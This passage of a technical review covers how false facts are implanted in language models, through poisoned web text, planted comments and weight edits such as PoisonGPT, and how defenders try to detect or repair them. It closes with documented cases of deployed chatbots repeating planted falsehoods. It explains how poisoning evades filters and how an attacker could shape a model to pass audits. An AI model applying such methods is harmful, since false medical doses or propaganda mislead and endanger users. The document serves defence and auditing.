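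False text is more likely to have damaged the Elementary Mathematics score. In the capital experiment, the poisoned model scored below the truthful one in all four orderings of the answer options, by an average of 3.0 points (interval 1.3 to 4.8). Across 57 subjects, a few such differences could arise by chance. Even if the effect is real, it would not lead an examiner to check what the model says about the capital of Spain.

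## Trials of detection and repair

General benchmarks miss most implanted facts, so defenders need other checks. They can examine the training text before training, the weights when they receive a model, or the model's internal workings, or they can check whether each answer is true.

### Records and filters before training

A *provenance record* lists where each training document came from and when the developer collected it. It can also include a *hash*, a short code computed from the document's contents. If an attacker buys an expired web address and puts new text there, the page's hash won't match the recorded one, so the developer can drop the page. Legitimate corrections also change the hash, so this check discards some good text too.

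Provenance records are less useful against planted comments, which Graf and colleagues studied, because the record for a page would correctly name a respectable site even though a stranger wrote some of the text. The records still help after an attack, because a developer who finds a false page can look up which models were trained on it.

Filters assess whole documents, and the ones that Graf and colleagues tested measure form rather than factual accuracy. The first rules in the Dolma 3 pipeline check a page against lists of blocked addresses and measure its length, word length, ratio of symbols to words, and repetition. A language classifier must then rate the page more than 65% likely to be in English, and the page must contain at least two very common words such as "the". The last classifier scores quality, with a pass mark that depends on the topic. Changing "4,000 mg" to "8,000 mg"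 on a medical page leaves almost all these measurements unchanged.

The results fit this explanation. After text extraction, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages of the same kind with their natural comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Even if the difference is real, the filters would remove only about a quarter of the planted comments that would have passed had they been natural. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference either, as it compares whole pages and can miss one comment repeated on many different pages.

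*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, describes having experts check for truth as impractical and too expensive. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, which would take one person about 25,000 years to read once at 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year.

### Checking the weights on arrival

A hash can also verify a model. The publisher computes one from the weights file and posts it, and the user computes another from the downloaded copy. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so comparing the two would expose edits like those Han and colleagues made. They call for thorough verification and strict control over access to medical models.

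The reference hash has to come from the real publisher. The fake "EleuterAI" page that offered PoisonGPT could have displayed a correct hash of the poisoned file. Only a comparison with EleutherAI's own file would have revealed the change.

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, not that the model's facts are true. If false text entered the pretraining data, the publisher's file contains the falsehood and every exact copy matches it. Legitimate changes also alter the hash. A hospital that downloads a version someone else has fine-tuned can use the hash to confirm that it received the file that person released, but not to check whether the changes included a false dose limit.

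A defender who has both the original and the altered weights can sometimes work out which fact changed. In a rank-one edit, every row of the difference W* − W is a multiple of one row, which is proportional to C⁻¹k. Multiplying that row by C therefore gives the direction of k, the edited subject's key. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the difference had the rows (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), so the common row is (1, −0.5). C had the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which gives

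C(1, −0.5) = (0.75, 0)

This points in the same direction as (1, 0), the key for acetaminophen. In a real model, the defender could estimate C from the original model, run a list of drug names through that model, and look for keys with a similar direction. Subtracting the difference reverses the edit, but so does using the original model.

This calculation follows from the ROME formula and applies only to edits of that form. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights in ways that don't reduce to a single key. If someone fine-tuned the model after the edit, the difference would contain both changes. A defender without the original matrix has only W*, and must find some sign of the edit without knowing what the matrix would contain otherwise.

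### Searching a finished model for poison

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested what a defender can find without a clean model or the training data. They built about 800 poisoned models from six open models with one billion to 70 billion weights. The attacks made the models answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a very negative tone, or speak badly of one person. None of the attacks planted a false fact, so the results apply to implanted facts only by analogy.

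In one trial, the most successful search tried the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens in around 150 test prompts each, then ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one.

The researchers obtained these figures under favourable conditions, because they put the trigger in the candidate list and knew where in the prompt it belonged. In some models, so many other tokens also caused the bad behaviour that the ranking did little to identify the trigger. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe.

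To separate triggers from such accidents, Hughes and colleagues measured how sensitive the link between a behaviour and the weights was to small changes in the input. They call this σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate:

ρ = σ₁(prompt with candidate) / σ₁(prompt alone)

A planted trigger tends to bypass the model's usual refusal mechanism, which makes ρ fall. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. The method needs a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents the behaviour, such as refusal or negative sentiment. There is no obvious direction for a false dose limit, because the altered model handles the question like any other request for a fact.

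The attack on one person's reputation comes closest to an implanted fact. Its trigger is any discussion of Elon Musk rather than a special word. In the strongest version at each model size, between 55% and 100% of relevant answers were negative about him, and at most 3% of answers to prompts without the trigger counted as successes. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the collection, because a defender who doesn't suspect that Musk is the target has no reason to test answers about him. They used a language model to judge whether answers were negative, but a model judging false facts would need the correct answers.

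They suggest that unusual TruthfulQA scores could reveal tampering. Scores changed by up to 10% in models trained to be negative, while average accuracy across four benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5%. But they measured these changes against a clean model with matching fine-tuning, which the defender in their scenario lacks. Scores also rose after some attacks and fell after others. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, the planted facts barely changed TruthfulQA scores, so a normal score would not rule out tampering.

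### Attempts at repair

*Activation patching* uses a clean copy of a model to correct an altered one. Churina and colleagues ran the same question through both models. At one layer, they replaced the poisoned model's vector at the last token of the question with the clean model's vector, then let the poisoned model finish the computation. They counted a fact as rescued if the poisoned model preferred the false answer before the replacement but not afterwards. At best, this rescued 56.8% of the facts that the poisoning had flipped.

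Patching worked best in late layers, between layers 29 and 36 in the three-billion-parameter model. This is expected because the vector at the patched position alone determines the next token after the final layer. Replacing it with the clean model's vector therefore makes the poisoned model predict the same token as the clean one. A successful patch shows where the models differ, but it doesn't prove that the poisoned model still stores the truth.

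Churina and colleagues conclude that strongly held falsehoods are harder to patch, but their correlations seem to show the opposite. The starting score, which they define as the correct answer's score minus the false one's, correlated with the gain from patching at −0.74 in the three-billion-weight model and −0.58 in the smallest. Patching therefore tended to have larger effects where the model favoured the falsehood more strongly. Such a falsehood could still be harder to reverse, because the correct answer needs a larger gain to overtake it.

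Repairing a model by patching requires things a defender may lack: a clean checkpoint of the same model, the question whose answer changed, and both the true and false answers. A developer who saved a checkpoint before each update could go back to it instead of patching. A hospital with only the altered copy could neither patch the model nor restore a clean version. Patching also leaves the weights poisoned, so the defender would have to patch the model again each time someone asked the question.

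Removing parts of a model requires no clean copy, but it can reduce general knowledge more than most hospitals would accept to remove one false fact. Hughes and colleagues tried it on their poisoned models, hoping that the planted behaviour occupied a small part of the network. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success of attacks on refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only around three-quarters of their MMLU score. For the attacks on tone, removing half of the heads or MLP layers reduced success from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to about 44%. At 90% removal, MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing, yet the negative tone became more common.

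Two other remedies, prompting and retrieval, do not change the model's weights. In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues tested both on their four-billion-parameter model with a poison rate of 0.001%. They put an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harm before each prompt. In the retrieval test, they gave the model the closest match from 23.5 million biomedical abstracts. Neither remedy significantly reduced harmful text.

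That result is weak evidence against these remedies. Poisoning at this rate caused a barely significant increase in harmful text, so even a remedy that removed the whole increase would be expected to have a barely significant effect in a sample of the same size. The model had also never learned to follow instructions, and Alber and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for one that had. Retraining on true statements is more direct, but Tian and Rizoiu found that it can restore correct answers without restoring performance on tasks that depend on them.

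### Screening answers with a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a screen that checks a model's answers, so it needs neither the weights nor the training data. It compares medical claims with a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relationship between them. They used BIOS, a graph drawn from biomedical papers, and removed synonyms, which left 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

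Suppose that an altered model writes "Insulin treats hypoglycemia". The screen would process it as follows:

1. GPT-4 extracts the claim as a triplet: insulin, treats, hypoglycemia.
2. MedCPT, a small model trained on searches of medical literature, converts each part into 768 numbers. The program then finds the concepts and relationship in the graph with the most similar numbers, unless there is an exact match. This allows "lung cancer" to match "lung carcinoma".
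3. The program looks for the resulting triplet in the graph. If it is there, the claim passes. If not, the claim fails.
4. If the original claim was negative, the program reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" first matches a positive claim that aspirin may treat this kind of bleeding in the brain. The graph doesn't contain that claim, so the negative statement passes.

The screen caught 81.3% of harmful triplets and 91.9% of harmful passages. The higher rate for passages is to be expected if one failed claim is enough to flag a passage.

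The third step treats every fact missing from the graph as false, although the graph may be incomplete. The program was 99.4% accurate when Alber and colleagues tested it on triplets taken from the graph and false ones made by shuffling them, but every true claim in that test was in the graph by design. On claims that GPT-4 had extracted from passages, accuracy fell to 72.4%, and manual extraction raised it only to 77.8%. Using a different medical database, the UMLS, gave worse results because it contained only about 11% of the true relationships.

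The screen may be especially weak at checking numbers. The relationships named in the supplement include "may treat", "may cause" and "contraindication", but none links a drug to a maximum dose. Unless the graph contains such facts elsewhere, the screen cannot distinguish a limit of 8,000 mg from one of 4,000 mg. It would have to ignore both claims, reject both, or match them to something irrelevant.

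### How many flags would be right

The abstract gives the screen's recall as 91.9% and its F1 score as 85.7%. *Recall* (R) is the share of harmful passages that the screen flags. *Precision* (P) is the share of flagged passages that are harmful. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.803

So about 80% of the flags in the test were right, which agrees with the figure in the supplement. That percentage depends on how many of the test passages were harmful. If their share is h, the screen correctly flags Rh of all passages and wrongly flags Rh(1 − P)/P, or 0.2255h. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of harmless passages gives the false-alarm rate:

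false-alarm rate = 0.2255 × h / (1 − h)

If half of the passages were harmful, the rate would be about 23%. However, the screen's published accuracy of 78.1% does not fit an even split. Its errors are the harmful passages it missed, 0.081h, and the harmless ones it flagged, 0.2255h. Together they must make up 21.9% of all passages:

0.3065h = 0.219, so h ≈ 0.71

About 71% of the test passages were therefore harmful, and the false-alarm rate was about 56%. A misprint is unlikely, because the scores for three other versions of the screen, with a different graph or matching model, also imply a harmful share of 71% to 72%. Only the scores for the version with manually extracted claims fit an even split, with a false-alarm rate of 22%. The two groups of scores apparently come from different sets of passages, perhaps because GPT-4 found no claims to check in some passages.

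Because 71% of the passages were harmful, a program that flagged every passage would have a precision of 71%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 83%. The screen's F1 score of 85.7% is only slightly better.

In normal use, harmful answers should be much rarer. The table shows the share of flags that would be right if recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same:

| Share of answers that are harmful | Flags that are right, with 56% false alarms | Flags that are right, with 23% false alarms |
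|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 80% |
| 10% | 15% | 31% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

If 1% of answers were harmful, 10,000 answers would include 100 harmful ones, and the screen would catch 92 of them. It would also flag about 5,600 of the 9,900 harmless answers at the higher false-alarm rate, or about 2,200 at the lower one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. The screen might perform better or worse on a commercial chatbot's prose.

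Recall does not measure how often a detector flags harmless text. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memories of AI agents, tests its detectors on both harmless and malicious text and reports false alarms as prominently as recall. Trials of other defences against implanted facts should do the same.

### What an audit should ask

Auditors can check a model for false facts before it goes into use. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* advises developers and health systems to test for adversarial misinformation and to compare answers with biomedical knowledge bases. The experiments on implanted facts suggest how to design such a test.

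A test needs to ask about each claim in many wordings, and Churina and colleagues used ten. Suppose a model states a falsehood in response to 20% of wordings. One question would detect it 20% of the time, while ten would detect it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if the answers were independent. Answers to related questions are correlated, so the benefit would be smaller.

The audit should also include tasks that depend on the claim without asking for it, such as checking a prescription. Tian and Rizoiu's models sometimes passed one kind of test and failed the other.

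An auditor needs another model for comparison, because clean models make mistakes too. Before any poisoning, one model in the experiments by Churina and colleagues failed three of the ten versions of the hockey question. It denied that the object was a puck, answered "hockey stick" when given a list of options that didn't include it, and gave the answer as 42 when asked for structured data. Without a record of the model's answers before poisoning, an auditor might blame an attacker for these errors. An earlier version of the same model is usually the easiest comparison to obtain. A matched control would be better, but only someone who can repeat the training can make one.

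Comparison works only if the questions cover the altered subject. Hughes and colleagues trained some poisoned models to imitate the original on all inputs without the trigger. In the runs where training did not damage the model, the attack on tone still succeeded about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. An attacker could use similar training to keep a model's other answers unchanged while altering one fact.

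The audit therefore needs a list of claims an attacker might want to falsify. It should include dose limits, drug interactions and reasons not to give a treatment, because errors could injure someone. It should also include claims about companies or products if somebody would profit from a lie. Obscure subjects need extra attention because there are fewer true documents to offset the false ones. A computer can easily test 2,000 claims in ten wordings each, but specialists must check the answers that differ from the comparison model's. If 3% of the claims produced a difference for innocent reasons, the specialists would have 60 false alarms to review.

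The main difficulty with any list is that the defender doesn't know which fact the attacker changed. A random selection of 2,000 triplets from the BIOS graph would have less than a 0.5% chance of including the altered fact. Choosing dangerous claims improves the odds, because an attacker also wants a falsehood that matters to somebody. But an attacker who knows the list can choose something outside it, so auditors should keep part of it secret and change it regularly. Even then, a clean audit covers only the facts it tested. A model could answer correctly on 2,000 drug facts and still give the 8,000 mg limit for acetaminophen if the list left out that drug.

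## Observations of deployed chatbots

People have planted falsehoods online that deployed chatbots then repeated. In the best-documented cases, the chatbot apparently found the false text by searching the web when a user asked the question. Retrieving text this way does not implant a false fact in the model. Press reports often describe both retrieval and implanting as poisoned training data, and an outsider can't always tell which has happened.

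### How to tell where a falsehood came from

Suppose a chatbot gives the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen as 8,000 mg. The most direct test of where the error came from is to switch off web search and ask again. If the chatbot now answers 4,000 mg, the false figure probably came from a page it looked up. If it still answers 8,000 mg, in several wordings and in fresh conversations, the figure probably comes from the model's weights, although that doesn't prove anyone planted it.

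Search can also hide a falsehood implanted in a model's weights. A model implanted with a false dose limit of 8,000 mg might give the correct limit of 4,000 mg whenever it searches, because it finds correct pages, and 8,000 mg when it doesn't. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulated searches. An audit that leaves search on can therefore miss an implanted falsehood.

Observers who can't switch search off have to rely on indirect clues:

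| Clue | What suggests retrieval | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | The answer links to a page that makes the false claim | The answer may not have come from the cited page, and some chatbots cite nothing |
| Age of the claim | The claim is newer than the model's training data | An older claim could have come from either place |
| Removal or correction of the page | The answer changes within days | Copies may remain online, or the developer may have updated the model in the meantime |

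Outsiders often can't complete these checks. Many products search the web automatically, and the AI summaries on search pages can't be generated without it. Some developers sell direct access to a model without search, but that model may differ from the one in the consumer product. Developers also rarely publish their training data, and they can replace a model before anyone has finished testing it. Only the owner or host of a false page can take it down to see whether the chatbot's answers change.

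### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Germain tried the simplest version of the attack, which he described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The article gave the results of an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked him first. Within about a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating his claim.

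The speed suggests retrieval rather than training, since pretraining a large model takes far longer than a day. The title of security writer Bruce Schneier's post about the test, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), suggests training instead. In a comment on the post, an anonymous reader quoted an answer that xAI's chatbot Grok had given by 25 February. Grok named Germain as the self-proclaimed champion, then explained that his article was a deliberate fake and that other chatbots had treated it as true. If the quotation is genuine, Grok was drawing on coverage only days old, which also suggests retrieval.

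The subject made the attack easy. Almost nobody had ever searched for hot-dog-eating technology journalists, as Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out, so one page could dominate the results. Researchers call a subject like this, with few reliable sources, a *data void*. A single false page about acetaminophen would have to compete with many accurate ones, so the test doesn't show that a chatbot would repeat a wrong dose as readily.

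Google reworded its spam policies on 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The policies now count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam, and Google may act against sites that do this, as Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reported. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, connected the change to the BBC's findings, but Google says it only clarified rules it already enforced. The policies cover Google Search, not other companies' chatbots or the text that developers collect for training.

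### Groups that feed falsehoods to AI systems

Some people now do this in groups. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum that began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by 19 August. AdNews calls it r/poison, while other coverage calls it r/poisonai. Its stated purpose is to discuss data poisoning and the programs that collect web text for AI companies. According to AdNews, such groups write their false stories as first-person accounts because AI systems favour that kind of text.

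The best-known success of such attacks involves the search engine DuckDuckGo. Tom's Guide reported the error in *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. The AI said Trump had died on 7 June after Vice-President J. D. Vance bit him, according to the Polish news site Forsal.pl, in *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* Forsal.pl reports only that the system may have taken the story from Reddit, where users had apparently spread it on purpose. Mateusz Łabuz, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, told the Polish news agency PAP that the users were trolling AI, knowing that some threads might eventually reach large language models.

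The word "lobotomising" implies lasting damage to a model, but the DuckDuckGo case is not evidence of that. A search summary normally draws on pages that the search engine has just found, and the supposed death was recent. To show an effect on the weights, someone would have to find a model that reports Trump's death with search switched off.

Reddit posts can enter training data through licensing deals. Forsal.pl reports that Reddit made a deal in February 2024 allowing Google to train its models on users' posts, and later made a similar one with OpenAI. Posts obtained this way do not have to survive a web crawl. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of surviving one. But developers can still filter licensed text, and a huge number of other documents treat Trump as alive, so a few hundred false posts about his death would probably have little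 effect.

Attacks through retrieval require much less text. Forsal.pl also describes *Deep-research agents can be poisoned via user-generated content*, a Cornell University study published in June 2026. The study found that 13 words on a retrieved page, from a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia, could make an AI research agent produce spam or scams fairly consistently.

Governments have paid for similar work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* recounts an August 2026 Guardian report on a website that posed as an American think tank and was meant to make chatbots argue for Israel. The site published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, within nine days. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, found that an advertising firm had built it and had received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through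 subcontracts. The magazine's columnist warns that such text becomes part of a model's training data, where its source disappears. That could happen, but she cites no test of a model showing that it did.

### The Pravda network

The most disputed case involves the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The network produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averages only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suggested that the intended audience was AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the people who coined the term, describes only a "potential intent".

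McKenzie Sadeghi and Isis Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, measured the effect in an audit titled *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (6 March 2025). They tested ten chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, Grok, Copilot, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Mistral's le Chat, Inflection's Pi and You.com's Smart Assistant. They prompted each chatbot about 15 false claims the network had spread, using a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, declined to answer in 18.22% and refuted it in 48.22%.

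Six weeks later, on 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a smaller academic audit and reached a different conclusion (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They adapted five prompts from NewsGuard's report, and based three on widely debunked claims and five on very specific claims in Pravda stories. In both Manchester and Bern, they entered each prompt four times per chatbot.

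| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 claims in three styles) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two teams roughly agree on how often chatbots link to the network. They disagree mainly on how often chatbots endorse its claims, probably in large part because their methods differ. NewsGuard's misinformation category includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malicious, and the published totals don't separate results by the three prompt styles.

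The wording of the questions may explain why NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues got different results for one false claim. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that the Ukrainian president had banned Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the answers linked to a Pravda site, according to their appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

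Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing the full set. In its methodology, NewsGuard describes the three prompt styles as typical of how people use chatbots. Its neutral questions also produced some false answers. When asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots answered yes and cited Pravda articles.

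NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* reports that 11 chatbots repeated false news claims in general 30.9% of the time, less than three points below the rate for the Pravda claims. The two tests used different claims, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the network's millions of articles made chatbots unusually likely to repeat its falsehoods.

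### Grooming or gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to Pravda sites to data voids. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow prompts, 14 of them for prompts from NewsGuard and 20 for prompts the researchers had matched to Pravda stories. The 96 answers about three widely debunked claims contained no such links. Chatbots used the links to support a false claim only four times.

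According to an article in Lawfare, both explanations can be right. Some false answers arise because a story has spread so widely through fringe sites that search engines pick it up, and others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. On this view, propagandists can exploit data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this but doubt that this network does, because it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They would expect a network targeting data voids to concentrate on obscure topics.

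That is a reasonable argument about intent, but it is less informative about the effect. A network that copies everything will fill some gaps in coverage unintentionally, and users who ask about those subjects will get the same false answers whether or not the gaps were targeted.

The data-void explanation also accounts for only part of the evidence. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood, so the other 17 must have had some other basis. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, and its answers were the least consistent, changing in 17% of comparisons between repeated prompts. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. The researchers consider hallucination less likely because they saw no invented web addresses and several chatbots supported the same claims, but they did not test for it. With only 13 prompts, a different selection could have changed the totals considerably.

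Neither audit tested whether the false claims were in the weights. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda links across all kinds of prompts, but links mostly show what a chatbot retrieved, and a falsehood learned in training would usually appear without one. NewsGuard's report confuses retrieval with training, referring to "retrieved data" in its opening sentence and later explaining grooming as the saturation of training data. Meduza's news article *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) repeats the confusion, with "training data" in the headline and a NewsGuard quote about "retrieved data" in the text.

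Chatbots almost certainly retrieved the effigy claim rather than recalling it from training. One cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, which was too recent for ordinary pretraining because NewsGuard published its audit only two weeks later. Later answers also changed in a way consistent with retrieval. In November, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) informally asked ChatGPT and Copilot about the effigy and Truth Social claims. Both rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers.

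Chatbots also did better in NewsGuard's own later audit. In *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, they repeated Pravda claims or failed to respond 24% of the time, compared with 51.77% in the first audit (the sum of its false answers and non-responses). Better coverage, blocked websites and updated models could all have contributed, but outsiders can't separate their effects.

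The German broadcaster DW describes another audit, covering ten claims in seven languages, in which just over a quarter of 2,100 answers were wrong. The Latvian news site Jauns.lv reports in *Eksperti brīdina* that researchers at Demos, a British think tank, tested five models and found that more than half of the answers rejected Russian falsehoods. Other answers used propaganda sources without explaining where they came from.

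The Pravda network's claims could still eventually influence model weights through Wikipedia, which many developers use as training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network's sites in Wikipedia's source lists. A link in a footnote doesn't add the linked article's text to the training data, but an editor who relies on that article may add its claims to Wikipedia.

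### Errors without an attacker

Chatbots also repeat many false claims that were not meant to target them. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about fake content and false claims circulating online. In an analysis published on 28 August, it reported 39 major errors over five months, on subjects including wars, AI-generated images and royal quarrels. This is a count, not a rate, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter an error.

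Some of the chatbots corrected themselves within days and cited Full Fact's own articles, which suggests they had retrieved new information. Others were still wrong after the fact-checkers had published a correction. The falsehood may have been in those chatbots' weights, or their searches may have kept returning the original false posts.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The chatbots were mostly right and resisted well-known myths. But on 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

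That error could come from weights trained before the change of government. If so, it would look to an outside observer just like an implanted fact, because it would be false, stated confidently and independent of any web page. Another error came from a miscalculation, which did not require any source to contain the wrong figure. On 4 August, Gemini gave the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year as 12,210. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, but not those on 1 August.

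Propaganda can also reach users without a disguised network, when chatbots cite openly state-run outlets. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reported that Forum AI, a start-up, had asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. They cited state-controlled media, including Russia's RT and China's Global Times, in 35% of answers on foreign policy. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

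### The lack of a confirmed case

None of these observations confirms that someone deliberately put a false fact into the weights of a chatbot in public use. PoisonGPT comes closest, but there is no evidence that anyone adopted it.

To confirm that a chatbot's false answer came from an attack, an investigator would have to reproduce the answer with search switched off, find the planted text or the edit to the model, and show that it caused the answer. For a commercial chatbot, only the developer has the records needed to do this. A developer that found an implanted falsehood might also correct it without telling anyone.

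How much the lack of a case should reassure people depends on the chance that someone would have discovered and reported one. Call that chance d. If an implanted fact exists, the probability of hearing nothing about it is 1 − d, and if none exists, the probability is 1 (ignoring false reports). By Bayes' rule,

odds after hearing nothing = odds before × (1 − d)

The lack of reports lowers the odds by only 5% if d is 5%, but would lower them by 90% if regular testing raised d to 90%.

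The chance of detecting a narrow falsehood is probably very small. NewsGuard, Alyukov and colleagues, and Full Fact chose questions about claims already in circulation or about matters of public interest. A false dose limit for one little-used drug would not be on any of their lists, and a patient who received it would have no reason to report it. The chance of detection is much higher for a falsehood about a famous person or a common question, because many users would see it and some would know it was wrong. The absence of reported attacks is therefore fair evidence against a large and obvious attack on a popular chatbot, but it is almost no evidence against a small one.
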